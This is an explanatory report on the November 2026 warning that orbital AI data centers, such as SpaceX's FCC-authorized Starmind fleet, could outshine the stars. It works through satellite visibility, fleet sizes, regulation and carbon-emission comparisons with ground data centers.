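# The warning that space data centers could obscure the night sky

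## What orbital data centers are and why they can be seen from the ground

Orbital data centers are satellites that carry AI chips and run them on solar power. In November 2026, a group of academic researchers warned that if such satellites multiply, they could replace stars as the "most visible points of light" over much of the world for much of the night, according to Novelly's *Space data centers could end stargazing as we know it* (2026). The researchers wrote for the Innovation for Cool Earth Forum (ICEF), an annual event that the Japanese government hosts. On 25 November, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorized Elon Musk's company SpaceX to deploy up to one million orbital data centers in a fleet called Starmind. It was the first US authorization for a network that processes data in orbit, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes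 SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026).

Data centers in space are appealing because they need no land, grid connection or cooling water. *Data Centers in Space* (2026), a primer from the US Government Accountability Office, lists those savings alongside the remaining engineering and economic barriers. The hardware in orbit today is small. In late 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a processor common in AI data centers (Scientific American, *Data Centers in Space Aren't as Wild as They Sound*). A year later, *Data centers in space* (Giella, 2026) still gave processing chips on a single satellite as the example of what already exists.

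### Chips, panels, radiators and lasers

SpaceX has published more about its design than its competitors have about theirs. Its product page, *Starmind*, gives the main figures for AI1, the first model. The satellite's chips draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 kilowatts at peak. The satellite is 20 meters tall when unfolded, with a wingspan of 70 meters, wider than a Boeing 747's. *Starmind* also lists 70 kilowatts per ton, which puts the mass at roughly two tons.

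Despite its size, one AI1 does the work of a single rack of servers. TechSpot (2026) reports that Musk compared its power draw to that of one Nvidia GB300 rack, which is rated at 140 kilowatts. A large data center on the ground holds thousands of racks. Supplying one gigawatt of computing would take about 8,300 satellites at 120 kilowatts each, which is the main reason the applications propose so many.

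Solar panels make up most of the wingspan. BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* reports that the array supplies 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square meter. That implies an area of 600 square meters, more than two tennis courts. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360 watts per square meter, so the array turns a little under a fifth of it into electricity.

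The radiators take up much of the rest. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. On the ground, air or water carries the heat away, but there is no air in orbit, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it from a surface. SpaceX presents this as an advantage, since heat "radiates freely" and the satellite needs no chillers or cooling towers. The GAO warns in its primer that space does not cool computing hardware efficiently. Both statements can be true because radiating heat takes very little energy but a lot of area. A surface at absolute temperature T gives off at most σT⁴ watts per square meter, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 57 °C (330 kelvin) that is about 670 watts, so 150 kilowatts of heat need at least 220 square meters of radiating surface. A real radiator needs more, because no material radiates perfectly and the panel also absorbs some heat from the Sun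 and Earth.

These rough calculations agree with what SpaceX told the FCC in May 2026. *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026), a study of how three proposed fleets would look from the ground, cites a cross-section of about 800 square meters for the whole satellite, including panels and radiators. In September SpaceX said the figure could grow to 1,500 square meters, while Starcloud gave 1,320 and Cowboy Space, another start-up, gave 3,870. For comparison, the solar panels of the International Space Station cover 2,250 square meters.

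The fourth component, the laser link, adds little to each satellite's size. Lasers connect the satellites with one another and with Starlink, SpaceX's existing fleet of internet satellites, which relays the results to the ground. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes these laser links as the system's main channel, alongside some radio frequencies.

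Some companies have considered larger structures. Starcloud has discussed an orbital data center that would draw five gigawatts by 2035. At AI1's 250 watts per square meter, that would take 20 square kilometers of panels, or a square about four and a half kilometers on a side. The applications now before the FCC instead describe fleets of separate satellites, and these fleets are the near-term concern for the night sky.

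### Sunlight above a dark ground

Satellites are visible from the ground because they reflect sunlight. During the day, the sky is too bright for them to stand out. After sunset, the ground is in Earth's shadow, but a satellite several hundred kilometers up is still in sunlight, just as a mountain peak stays lit after the valley below has gone dark. The satellite therefore appears as a bright point against a dark sky. It fades when it enters the shadow too, and before dawn the sequence runs in reverse.

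How long this lasts depends on altitude. Close to Earth the shadow is very nearly a cylinder as wide as the planet. When the Sun stands d degrees below the horizon, the upper edge of the shadow lies directly above the observer at a height of

h = R × (1/cos d − 1),

where R is Earth's radius, 6,378 kilometers. Satellites overhead shine if they fly higher than h. Astronomers count the sky as fully dark once the Sun is 18 degrees down, and at that moment h is only about 330 kilometers. Every orbital data center in the current applications would fly above that.

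The table gives the result for three altitudes, for an observer on the equator at an equinox, when the Sun sinks fastest, at 15 degrees an hour. The lowest, 600 kilometers, is AI1's altitude according to TechSpot. The middle one, just over 1,000 kilometers, is the top of the range that the FCC authorized for Starmind, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). The highest, 1,800 kilometers, is the top of Blue Origin's proposed range.

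| Altitude | Sun's depth below the horizon when an overhead satellite goes dark | Time after sunset | Time after full darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 km | 24° | 1 h 36 min | 24 min |
| 1,000 km | 30° | 2 h 1 min | 49 min |
| 1,800 km | 39° | 2 h 35 min | 1 h 23 min |

These times apply to satellites directly overhead. In the evening, Earth's shadow rises in the east, so satellites low in the west stay bright for longer. Farther from the equator, the Sun sets at a shallower angle, so all the times are longer. At 50 degrees north in late June, the Sun never gets more than about 17 degrees below the horizon, so a satellite passing overhead at 600 kilometers is sunlit even at midnight.

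For this reason, the International Astronomical Union (IAU), the world body of professional astronomers, recommends that operators keep satellites below 600 kilometers. Boley and colleagues call the recommendation a compromise. A lower satellite looks brighter because it is closer, but it spends more of the night in Earth's shadow.

### Orbits that follow the line between day and night

The operator of an orbital data center wants to keep it in sunlight, because a satellite in shadow produces no power. Most proposals therefore use a dawn-dusk orbit, which passes close to both poles and follows the line between Earth's day and night sides, so that the solar panels can face the Sun almost all the time.

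An orbit would not normally stay above the day-night line. Its plane stays roughly fixed relative to the stars while Earth travels around the Sun, so after three months the satellite would be passing over places where it is noon or midnight. The extra mass in Earth's equatorial bulge can correct this by pulling on the satellite and slowly turning the plane of its orbit, at a rate that depends on altitude and tilt. With the right tilt, the plane turns once a year and keeps pace with the Sun. This is called a sun-synchronous orbit. Blue Origin's application gives tilts between 97 and 104 degrees for altitudes from 500 to 1,800 kilometers, where a tilt of 90 degrees would take a satellite exactly over the poles.

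Seen from the ground, thousands of satellites in such an orbit form a ring. As Earth turns, each place passes under the ring twice a day, at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. solar time. Samantha Lawler, who wrote *Rings in the Sky* with two others, said in *An artificial 'Saturn's ring' of satellites could soon fill the sky* that the evening pass would fall between 6 and 8 p.m. and the other just before dawn, and that the effect would be worse in winter.

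The ring would keep the same daily schedule all year, but the length of the night changes, so its visibility depends on the season. At most latitudes, nobody would notice it at six in the evening in summer, when it is still daylight, but by that time in winter it is dusk or later. At La Serena in Chile, about 30 degrees south, six o'clock in June and July falls around the start of astronomical twilight, the last stage before full darkness. Boley and colleagues find that at latitudes above 60 degrees, part of the ring would stay above the horizon all night in winter. Away from the equator, satellites in ordinary, less tilted orbits follow the opposite pattern and are visible for longest in summer.

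At the altitudes in SpaceX's filings, sunlight would not be quite continuous, although the company's page states that AI1 will "capture continuous solar power" in its sun-synchronous orbit. A dawn-dusk satellite has sunlight all year only above about 1,400 kilometers. At that height, a sun-synchronous orbit is tilted about 11 degrees past the poles, and Earth's axis is tilted 23.4 degrees. Around one solstice the two angles add up, and one end of the ring swings about 35 degrees into the night side. The shadow formula above gives a height of about 1,400 kilometers for that angle, and Boley and colleagues reach the same figure. The SpaceX rings they modeled lie between 565 and 1,002 kilometers, so for part of the year some of the satellites would cross Earth's shadow on every orbit, roughly every 90 minutes, and run on batteries or pause their work.

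The rings hold only about half of the SpaceX fleet. In the layout that Boley and colleagues drew from the company's filings, 598,720 satellites would fly in two crossing dawn-dusk rings, and another 599,400 would fly in a broad shell tilted about 30 degrees to the equator. The total of about 1.2 million is more than the million in the application, and SpaceX does not explain the difference in its documents. The satellites in the shell would pass in and out of shadow on every orbit all year, as most Starlink satellites do now. From the tropics and the middle latitudes, they would appear across large parts of the sky in twilight. At 50 degrees north or south, they would never rise more than about 10 degrees above the horizon.

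### The magnitude scale

Whether anyone notices a sunlit satellite depends on its brightness, which astronomers measure in magnitudes. A lower magnitude means a brighter object. A difference of five magnitudes is a factor of exactly 100 in brightness, so a difference of one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5. In general, a difference of Δm magnitudes is a brightness factor of 10 to the power 0.4 × Δm.

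Under a dark sky, the naked eye can see objects as faint as about magnitude 6. The IAU asks operators to keep their satellites fainter than magnitude 7, just too faint to see. The limit is somewhat stricter for orbits above 550 kilometers (about 7.6 at 1,000 kilometers), because a higher satellite moves more slowly across a telescope's detector and leaves more light at each spot. A satellite of magnitude 4 is easy to see from the countryside. Each step in magnitude changes brightness by a factor of about 2.5, so to meet the magnitude 7 limit, its operator would have to cut the light it reflects toward the ground to about one sixteenth.

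A satellite with four times the reflecting area of another appears 1.5 magnitudes brighter if the material and angle are the same. Doubling a satellite's distance cuts the light that reaches the observer to a quarter, which makes it 1.5 magnitudes fainter. A higher orbit therefore dims each satellite somewhat but keeps more of them in sunlight.

Faint stars greatly outnumber bright ones. Boley and colleagues counted the stars in a standard catalogue, allowed for the light that air absorbs, and estimated that a person can see about 56 stars brighter than magnitude 3 across the whole sky at any one moment, 500 brighter than magnitude 5 and 1,700 brighter than magnitude 6. Magnitude 5 is roughly the limit of what is visible under moderate light pollution. A few hundred satellites of that brightness above the horizon at once would rival the visible stars in number, and a fleet does not have to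 be very large to put that many there.

### Who has applied for what

SpaceX was the first to apply, on 30 January 2026. Starcloud followed in February and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, on 19 March, according to EvoDefence's *Orbital compute briefing* (2026). Cowboy Space's FCC file number is dated 23 March. The Secure World Foundation (2026), a group that works on the safe and sustainable use of space, lists Starcloud's application among several, each for tens of thousands of satellites or more.

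| Applicant and fleet | Satellites, up to | Application (2026) | Multiple of today's Starlink fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Starmind | 1,000,000 | 30 January | 91 |
| Starcloud | 88,000 | February | 8 |
| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise | 51,600 | 19 March | 4.7 |
| Cowboy Space, Stampede | 20,000 | March | 1.8 |

The last column assumes 11,000 Starlink satellites, a figure that Grossman (2026), in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites*, takes from the British newspaper *The Independent*. The newspaper also put Musk's share at two thirds of all active satellites, which implies a total of about 16,500. Starmind at full size would have about 60 times that many. The other three applications, excluding SpaceX's, total about 160,000 satellites, nearly ten times the number now active. The numbers in the applications are upper limits, and Caleb Henry of the market research firm Quilty Space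 told Novelly that companies may file for more satellites than they will launch.

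## The November 2026 report and its case for caution

ICEF published the warning in *Space-based Data Centers*, its annual roadmap, in November 2026. The lead author, David Sandalow, is a fellow at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy (CGEP) and chairs ICEF's roadmap project. Novelly, who covered the report for the news site Axios on 15 November, calls the team "top academic researchers" and names only Sandalow.

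The forum's roadmaps examine how new technologies can contribute to the transition to clean energy, according to ICEF's *Roadmap* web page. They include the views of industry, universities and governments. The 2025 edition was about data centers on the ground. It covered their power demand, greenhouse gas emissions and water use, proposed ways to reduce them, and included a text box on local opposition. The 2026 edition follows from it because companies now hope to escape many of these burdens by moving data centers into orbit. Its advice amounts to holding a new technology back, which is unusual for such a series.

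Sandalow's co-authors in 2025 included Alexis Abramson, dean of the Columbia Climate School, Julio Friedmann and Colin McCormick of the company Carbon Direct, and Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, according to CGEP's *The Sustainable Data Centers Roadmap*. Columbia Climate School's *AI Data Centers* announced a Columbia event on 20 October 2026 at which the lead authors would present a "major new report" on space data centers. The featured speakers were Abramson, Sandalow, the former International Energy Agency head Nobuo Tanaka, and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. The announcement does not give the report's title or list its authors, but its questions match the three parts of the ICEF roadmap: whether space data centers are feasible, what risks large constellations would create, and whether present rules are adequate.

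### Feasibility, harms and governance

The roadmap opens with six main messages, a list of findings and recommendations, and an essay on the growing momentum behind space data centers.

The first part of the report covers feasibility. It has an introduction and chapters on power, cooling, radiation, launch capacity and vulnerability to attack, with text boxes on software and on a reference design for an orbital data center. Charged particles from the Sun and deep space can corrupt a chip's memory and slowly damage its circuits, and satellites fly above the air that shields computers on the ground. Novelly points out that orbital data centers could also become targets in a war if the US military adopts them.

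The second part has a chapter on each of four kinds of harm: effects on the night sky and astronomy, orbital congestion and debris, damage to the ozone layer, and emissions of greenhouse gases and black carbon (soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it). A text box covers casualties and damage on the ground. The roadmap also assesses possible benefits, including less strain on power grids and lower demand for land and water.

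The effects on the sky and the risk of collisions depend mainly on how many satellites are in orbit at once, while damage to the ozone layer and the climate depends more on how many are launched and re-enter the atmosphere each year. The pollution would therefore continue after the fleet stopped growing. If each satellite lasted five years, for example, a fleet of one million would need 200,000 replacements a year, and the same number of old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere.

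The third part covers governance, with one chapter on current laws and institutions and another on the main issues and recommendations. A text box covers safety lessons from the regulation of autonomous vehicles. Regulators faced a similar problem with driverless cars, because they had to decide how many to allow on public roads before anyone knew how safe the cars were.

The warning, as Novelly's article describes it, is that companies and policymakers "should proceed with great caution". Thousands of data centers moving at 17,000 miles (about 27,000 kilometers) per hour would create a growing "risk of collisions" and dangerous debris. Launching them would emit greenhouse gases and black carbon. Governments and companies should wait until the "risks and impacts are better understood and well managed". The article takes its headline from the warning about the night sky.

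### What the researchers claim about the sky

The researchers write that across much of the world, and for much of the night, the "most visible points of light" overhead "could be satellites, not stars". Novelly adds that this could happen if space data centers proliferate.

Axios's article opens with a stronger claim, that networks of space data centers "could make it nearly impossible for humans to stargaze". That does not follow from the quoted sentence. A satellite is a moving point of light that doesn't dim the stars around it or hide them for more than an instant, so a person could still see the stars in a sky with more satellites than stars. Stargazing would become nearly impossible only if the satellites brightened the sky background enough to drown out faint stars, or were so numerous that people could no longer pick out the constellations.

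Another expert says in CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* that the data centers "would be visible from everybody's backyard", a much weaker claim than Axios's. The astronomer John Barentine comes closer to Axios's claim in Sky & Telescope's *SpaceX Aims to Launch 1 Million AI Data Center Satellites*, where he says that SpaceX's plan "would really endanger the hobby" of stargazing. He adds, however, that too little technical detail was available to calculate how bright the satellites would be.

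The phrase "most visible points of light" is ambiguous. It could mean most of the points that a person can see, or the most conspicuous ones, as Novelly suggests by putting "the" before the quotation. Boley and colleagues counted only about 56 stars brighter than magnitude 3 visible at any one moment, so a hundred or so very bright satellites above the horizon could become the most conspicuous points. To make up most of the visible points under a dark sky, satellites would have to outnumber about 1,700 stars.

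### How large a fleet the claim requires

The quoted sentence doesn't give a fleet size. Novelly writes of tens of thousands of AI computers in orbit, while the Columbia Climate School announcement mentions more than one million satellites "in the decades ahead" if companies carry out all current proposals. Simple geometry shows which of these numbers would be enough to obscure the night sky.

An observer can see only the satellites above the horizon. If a fleet covers the globe evenly at altitude h, the share above the horizon at any moment is

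h / (2 × (R + h)),

where R is again Earth's radius. At 600 kilometers the share is 4.3 percent. The table uses this formula to estimate how many satellites would match the 1,700 visible stars, on the generous assumption that every satellite above the horizon is sunlit and bright enough to see. The last column applies a stricter test. It counts only the part of the sky more than 30 degrees above the horizon, which is half of the visible sky and holds roughly 850 of the stars.

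| Altitude | Share of fleet above the horizon | Fleet that would match the stars in the whole visible sky | Fleet that would match the stars above 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 km | 4.3% | 40,000 | 190,000 |
| 1,000 km | 6.8% | 25,000 | 84,000 |
| 1,800 km | 11% | 15,000 | 37,000 |

The two fleet sizes are far apart because most satellites above the horizon are low in the sky. At an altitude of 600 kilometers, nine in ten are less than 30 degrees up. A satellite on the horizon is about 2,800 kilometers away, nearly five times as far as one overhead, so it is more than three magnitudes fainter even before the air absorbs some of its light. The stricter test is therefore closer to what a stargazer would notice. Starmind at full size would easily exceed the fleet size that test requires, while the smaller proposals would reach it only at higher altitudes or in combination. Real fleets would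 also be less evenly spread than assumed here, since many satellites would fly in dawn-dusk rings.

Whether satellites outnumber visible stars depends on their brightness as well as their number. If the 16,500 or so satellites active today all flew at 600 kilometers, about 700 would be above the horizon at any moment, more than the 500 stars brighter than magnitude 5. Most of these satellites can't be seen because they are too faint for the eye or are in Earth's shadow. With a million satellites at the same altitude, about 43,000 would be above the horizon, and they would match the stars in number even if only one in 25 were sunlit and visible. The researchers' claim is therefore plausible for a fleet of Starmind's size unless SpaceX makes nearly all of its satellites too faint to see. Detailed modeling also supports the claim. Scientific American reports that satellites could outnumber visible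 stars by a factor of 100 in the most extreme case.

Whether satellites are sunlit for "much of the night" depends on their altitude and the season. At the equator at an equinox, satellites passing overhead at 600 kilometers are sunlit for a little over a quarter of the night, counting both evening and morning. At 1,800 kilometers, the share is more than two fifths. According to Sky & Telescope, Barentine expects the SpaceX satellites to be visible "probably all night long over much of the Earth".

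Today's satellites are visible for less of the night. Rayworth, Vida and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits*, recorded about 25,000 tracks of 5,118 satellites from a mid-northern site in late 2024 and found that the satellites were visible mostly in the two hours after sunset and the two hours before sunrise. For satellites to dominate much of a long winter night at that latitude, many would have to fly in higher orbits or in rings that stay in sunlight.

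### The argument for going slowly

Sandalow told Novelly that there are still "unknown unknowns" about the effects of space data centers, meaning risks that nobody has yet identified. Sandalow therefore thinks any deployment "should happen slowly and with care", and that companies should not launch large numbers of satellites just to see what happens.

For many of the gaps in knowledge, researchers know what they need to find out but lack the data. One example is the missing brightness figures that Barentine mentioned. Another is the effect of launches on the upper atmosphere. *Putting One Million SpaceX Data Centers in Space* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a study in which Eloise Marais and Connor Barker of University College London estimated that launching SpaceX's fleet could raise pollution from rocket launches more than 150-fold. They had to make major assumptions, partly because SpaceX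 had not disclosed some basic information. It is unclear, for instance, how much nitrogen oxide the company's reusable Super Heavy booster will release.

Companies could fill gaps like these before they launch a large fleet, by publishing designs, measuring exhaust and testing how much light a satellite reflects. But some problems that no one has foreseen will show up only once satellites are flying, so a complete halt would leave them undiscovered. This is a reason to start with a small fleet, watch it closely and expand only if the results are acceptable, which is closer to Sandalow's "slowly" than to a ban.

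Starlink's history supports setting conditions early. Astronomers drew up their brightness limit at a conference held within a year of the first Starlink launches in 2019, but the constellation was already growing. Rayworth and colleagues found that in late 2024, Starlink satellites still exceeded the limit on roughly a quarter of all geometrically possible passes. For China's Guowang constellation, which was only beginning to grow, the figure was more than half.

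The case for caution is stronger if the harm is hard to undo. Sandalow's comments to Axios are about unknown risks and do not mention permanence. But in Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*, Ruskin Hartley, who heads DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, says that the projects "could permanently alter the night sky as we know it".

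"Permanently" is probably too strong a word for the physical effect on the sky's appearance, because a constellation lasts only as long as its operator keeps replacing worn-out satellites. If SpaceX stopped launching and brought its old satellites down, the stars would again be the main lights in the sky. But by then customers would depend on the computing and investors would have paid for it, so a government would find it much harder to shut down a working fleet than to refuse permission for a planned one. Operators also can't bring debris down as they can working satellites, and at 1,000 kilometers, where the air is extremely thin, fragments can stay in orbit for centuries.

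Waiting would also postpone any relief that orbital data centers bring to power grids and any savings of land and water. A delay in one country may not slow the others. Most of the activity is in the United States, but companies have begun work in at least a dozen countries, according to the Columbia Climate School announcement. Novelly cites Quilty Space figures showing that investment tied to orbital data centers rose from about $197 million in 2025 to $1.11 billion in 2026 by mid-November. That is a tiny fraction of what a million satellites would cost, so regulators still have time to set conditions before companies commit most of the money.

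Henry's doubts about the applications leave the size of the fleets uncertain, but that is a poor reason to put off making rules for them. Strict conditions on large fleets will burden companies little if they never launch most of the satellites, and will matter a great deal if they do.

### From caution to rules

The calls for caution differ in strictness. In Novelly's paraphrase, the researchers want governments and companies to wait before putting data centers in orbit. Sandalow would accept slow, careful deployment. ICEF describes the recommendations as ways for policymakers and industry to manage risks "while this emerging technology develops", which implies that some development will go ahead. Pausing large fleets while allowing small test satellites would be consistent with all three positions.

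A coalition has petitioned the FCC for such a pause. According to Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, the petition asks the agency to stop licensing orbital data centers until it has completed a programmatic environmental review, which examines a whole class of projects together. This kind of review is well suited to assessing effects on the night sky, because the public would see all the fleets at once, even if each applicant could argue that its own adds only a little.

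A brightness limit would directly address the effect on the night sky. Astronomers already recommend one, but it is not binding, and operators differ widely in how well they meet it. OneWeb, an internet constellation, had the best record among the major operators in the survey, exceeding the limit on only about one in twenty possible passes. Rayworth and colleagues conclude that operators can dim their satellites effectively with current technology. But OneWeb's satellites are far smaller than AI1, so its record does not show that SpaceX could dim a data center 70 meters across as effectively.

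Even a strict brightness limit on each satellite would not settle how many there should be. If every satellite always met the magnitude 7 limit, none would be visible to the naked eye, however large the fleet. But the fleet would still leave trails on telescope images, brighten the sky background and crowd the orbits. These effects grow with the number of satellites, and only a limit on numbers or total reflecting area would contain them.

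## The case for putting data centers in orbit, and whether it is cleaner

A limit on the number of satellites would hold back companies that are trying to solve a real problem. AI needs more electricity every year, and power grids grow slowly. Feilden, Oltean and Johnston (2024) made this argument on behalf of the start-up now called Starcloud in *Why we should train AI in space*. They expected AI developers to need clusters of several gigawatts from 2027, up from about 100 megawatts for large data centers at the time. A five-gigawatt cluster would use more power than the largest US power plant can produce.

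Others expect demand to grow much further. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, estimates that a country will need terawatts (thousands of gigawatts) of power to stay competitive in AI. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, describe Google's plan for clusters of satellites that carry its own AI chips. The Sun emits more than 100 trillion times as much power as humanity's total electricity production, and they argue that tapping it more directly will probably eventually be the best way to power AI. They think dawn-dusk orbits have room for terawatts of computing.

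SpaceX has made a similar case to the FCC. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's application presents the fleet as a first step toward a civilization that can "harness the Sun's full power", and as a cheaper and greener alternative to data centers on land. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), its reply to objectors that March, calls orbital data centers the most "ecologically sustainable way to build critical computing infrastructure".

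The builders' strongest argument is that data centers have room to grow in orbit, but that growth would also have the worst consequences for the night sky. Starmind at full size would supply 120 gigawatts. Supplying one terawatt would take more than eight million satellites like AI1.

### Sunlight without night or weather

A power source's capacity factor is the energy it delivers divided by what it would deliver at full power all the time. Night alone keeps a solar panel on the ground below 50 percent. Feilden and colleagues give a median of 24 percent for American solar farms and less than 10 percent for typical projects in northern Europe, compared with more than 95 percent in a dawn-dusk orbit. Sunlight is also about 40 percent stronger above the atmosphere. Together, these differences mean a panel in orbit would generate about 5.5 times as much energy as one at the median American solar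 farm (95 ÷ 24 × 1.4), which is consistent with their claim of over five times as much.

Other estimates differ mainly because they assume a different site on the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a panel in orbit produces up to eight times as much energy as one at middle latitudes. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates three to five times as much as a panel at a good site. The lower range is the fairer comparison, since a company can build its solar farm in a desert. But even a desert panel produces nothing at night, so a data center on the ground that runs around the clock also needs batteries, a grid connection or a gas plant.

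Half of Starmind would fly outside the dawn-dusk rings, where a satellite can spend about a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow. By Starcloud's method, such a satellite's advantage over an American solar farm would be a factor of about four instead of 5.5.

### Land, water and permits

An orbital data center needs no cooling water, and no land apart from launch sites and ground stations. Feilden and colleagues estimate that a 40-megawatt data center on the ground uses 1.7 million tons of water over ten years, at half a liter per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, matching Starmind's computing on the ground would take about half a cubic kilometer of water a year. By their figures, solar panels on the ground would need over five times the area of an array in orbit, or more than 80 square kilometers for a five-gigawatt data center.

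Speed may matter even more to the companies. Feilden and colleagues write that large energy projects in Western countries often take a decade or longer because of permits, rights of way, limits on transmission lines and environmental reviews. They give the example of Musk's AI company xAI, which ran its Memphis cluster on temporary gas generators because the grid could not yet supply enough power. A satellite operator deals with far fewer authorities, although an American one still needs an FCC license and must show that its satellites are unlikely to collide with anything.

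Since that paper appeared, public opposition has made building on the ground harder. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their local area, including 48 percent of all respondents who were strongly opposed. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, found for the Pew Research Center that opinion had worsened between January and September, though many people were unsure or knew little about data centers.

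On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local data center measures, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that all but one went against data centers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio communities banned all data centers. A measure in Wisconsin will require voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

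Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the votes to anger over utility bills and pollution, and to a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers.

The votes show that data centers are getting harder to build on the ground in some places, but not that suitable sites have run out. They cover a small part of the country, some were only advisory, and a company that Conneaut turns away can try another town. They also don't show that people would rather have data centers in orbit. A 25-megawatt data center, the largest that Conneaut now allows, mostly affects its neighbors, who can vote on it. The same computing in orbit would take about 210 AI1 satellites, which would pass over much of the world, and most people below would have no say.

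Starcloud's paper has only one sentence about the night sky. Feilden and colleagues expect little effect on astronomy because the satellites would be visible only at dawn and dusk, when the sky is too bright for most observations. But satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit can also be visible after dark, depending on season and latitude.

### How much carbon each kilowatt-hour costs

Starcloud estimates that an orbital data center could have a tenth of the carbon emissions of one on the ground. The ground data center in this comparison runs on natural gas generators, according to Scientific American. The figure does not appear in Starcloud's 2024 paper, which instead cites ASCEND, a study for the European Commission, as proof that orbital data centers will significantly reduce emissions. Carbone 4, the consultancy that did the carbon analysis for ASCEND, describes the aim more narrowly in *Are space-based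 data centers a key to decarbonizing the digital sector?* as finding the technical conditions under which orbit could be cleaner.

A group at Saarland University in Germany reached the opposite conclusion from Starcloud's. Ohs, Stock and colleagues (2025), in *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit*, found that computing in orbit emits significantly more than computing on the ground, even under optimistic assumptions. Their calculation starts with the emissions for each kilogram that a rocket carries. For SpaceX's Falcon 9, they add three amounts:

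- 490 tons of CO₂ from burning the fuel
- a twentieth of the emissions from making the first stage, which they assume flies 20 times
- all the emissions from making the second stage, which flies once

Dividing this by a payload of 17.5 tons gives 35.5 kilograms per kilogram of payload. Re-entry adds 16.2, because the heat turns some of the surrounding air into nitrogen oxides, which the group converts into an equivalent amount of CO₂ (CO₂e). The total is 51.7. For Starship, SpaceX's larger rocket, the group gets 34.4, assuming it carries 150 tons and both stages fly 20 times.

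They then spread the emissions over the electricity that a power system supplies during a five-year mission. Solar panels alone account for 14.0 grams of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour on the ground, 15.9 in orbit with Falcon 9 and 13.5 with Starship. These figures are close because the stronger sunlight in orbit roughly offsets the emissions from the launch. The large difference comes from the battery. Both systems need one in the dark, but only the satellite operator has to launch it and later burn it up. With the battery, the ground system emits 34 grams per kilowatt-hour and the orbital one emits 165 with Falcon 9 or 134 with Starship.

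The orbital totals look too high, because they don't follow from the launch and re-entry figures in the same paper. The example battery stores four kilowatt-hours and weighs 15 kilograms. Making it emits 400 kilograms of CO₂e, and launching it on a Falcon 9 and burning it up on re-entry adds 15 × 51.7, or about 776. The battery delivers 20,000 kilowatt-hours in its lifetime, so it emits 59 grams per kilowatt-hour. The panels add 7.5, for a total of about 66 grams with Falcon 9, or about 52 with Starship. The published totals appear to rest on a re-entry figure more than eight times higher than the one the paper states. Orbital power still emits more than solar power with batteries on the ground, but by a factor of about two or less rather than four or five.

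*Orbital AI Computing* (2026) also gives much higher emissions for orbit than for the ground, at 161 to 266 grams against 34.04. The figure is lower for a powerful Nvidia server (198 grams) than for a small low-power computer (266 grams) because the server spreads the launch emissions over more energy. The ground figure is the same as the Saarland one, so the study probably uses the same model and is not independent confirmation.

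The remaining disagreement is mostly about the alternative on the ground. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) uses a figure of 500 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour for natural gas. Carbon Trust, a climate consultancy, estimates that a five-gigawatt data center on the US grid would emit about 13.5 million tons of CO₂e a year, which works out to about 310 grams per kilowatt-hour.

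| Power source | Grams of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour | How many times more gas emits |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas on the ground | 500 | 1 |
| US grid | 310 | 1.6 |
| Orbit, total published by Ohs and colleagues | 134–165 | 3–3.7 |
| Orbit, recalculated from their launch and re-entry figures | 52–66 | 7.5–9.6 |
| Solar panels and batteries on the ground | 34 | 15 |
| Nordic grid | close to 0 | very large |

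With the recalculated figures, the Saarland model comes close to Starcloud's factor of ten. An orbital data center would be much cleaner than one powered by gas but dirtier than one powered by solar and batteries. Carbon Trust finds that, compared with a data center on a Nordic grid, an orbital one would fall far short of making up for its launch emissions within the useful life of its chips.

The environmental benefit depends on what a company would build if it stayed on the ground. A company that would otherwise burn gas, as xAI did in Memphis, could cut its carbon emissions substantially by moving to orbit. In its filing, SpaceX compares its fleet with "fossil fuel-dependent electricity", which is realistic for much of the United States today. But the fleet would take years to build, and the grid may become cleaner in that time.

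### Batteries, weight and lifetime

Ohs and colleagues add the full emissions from storage to every kilowatt-hour, as if all the electricity passed through the battery. This overstates the emissions of a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, which would store very little. Two other assumptions favor the satellite. Ohs and colleagues assume that a square meter of panel in orbit supplies 1,367 watts, which is all the sunlight that falls on it, while AI1's array would supply 250. They also count only five years of use from the ground panels, although such panels usually last for decades. However, they favor the ground panels by assuming that they produce full power day and night.

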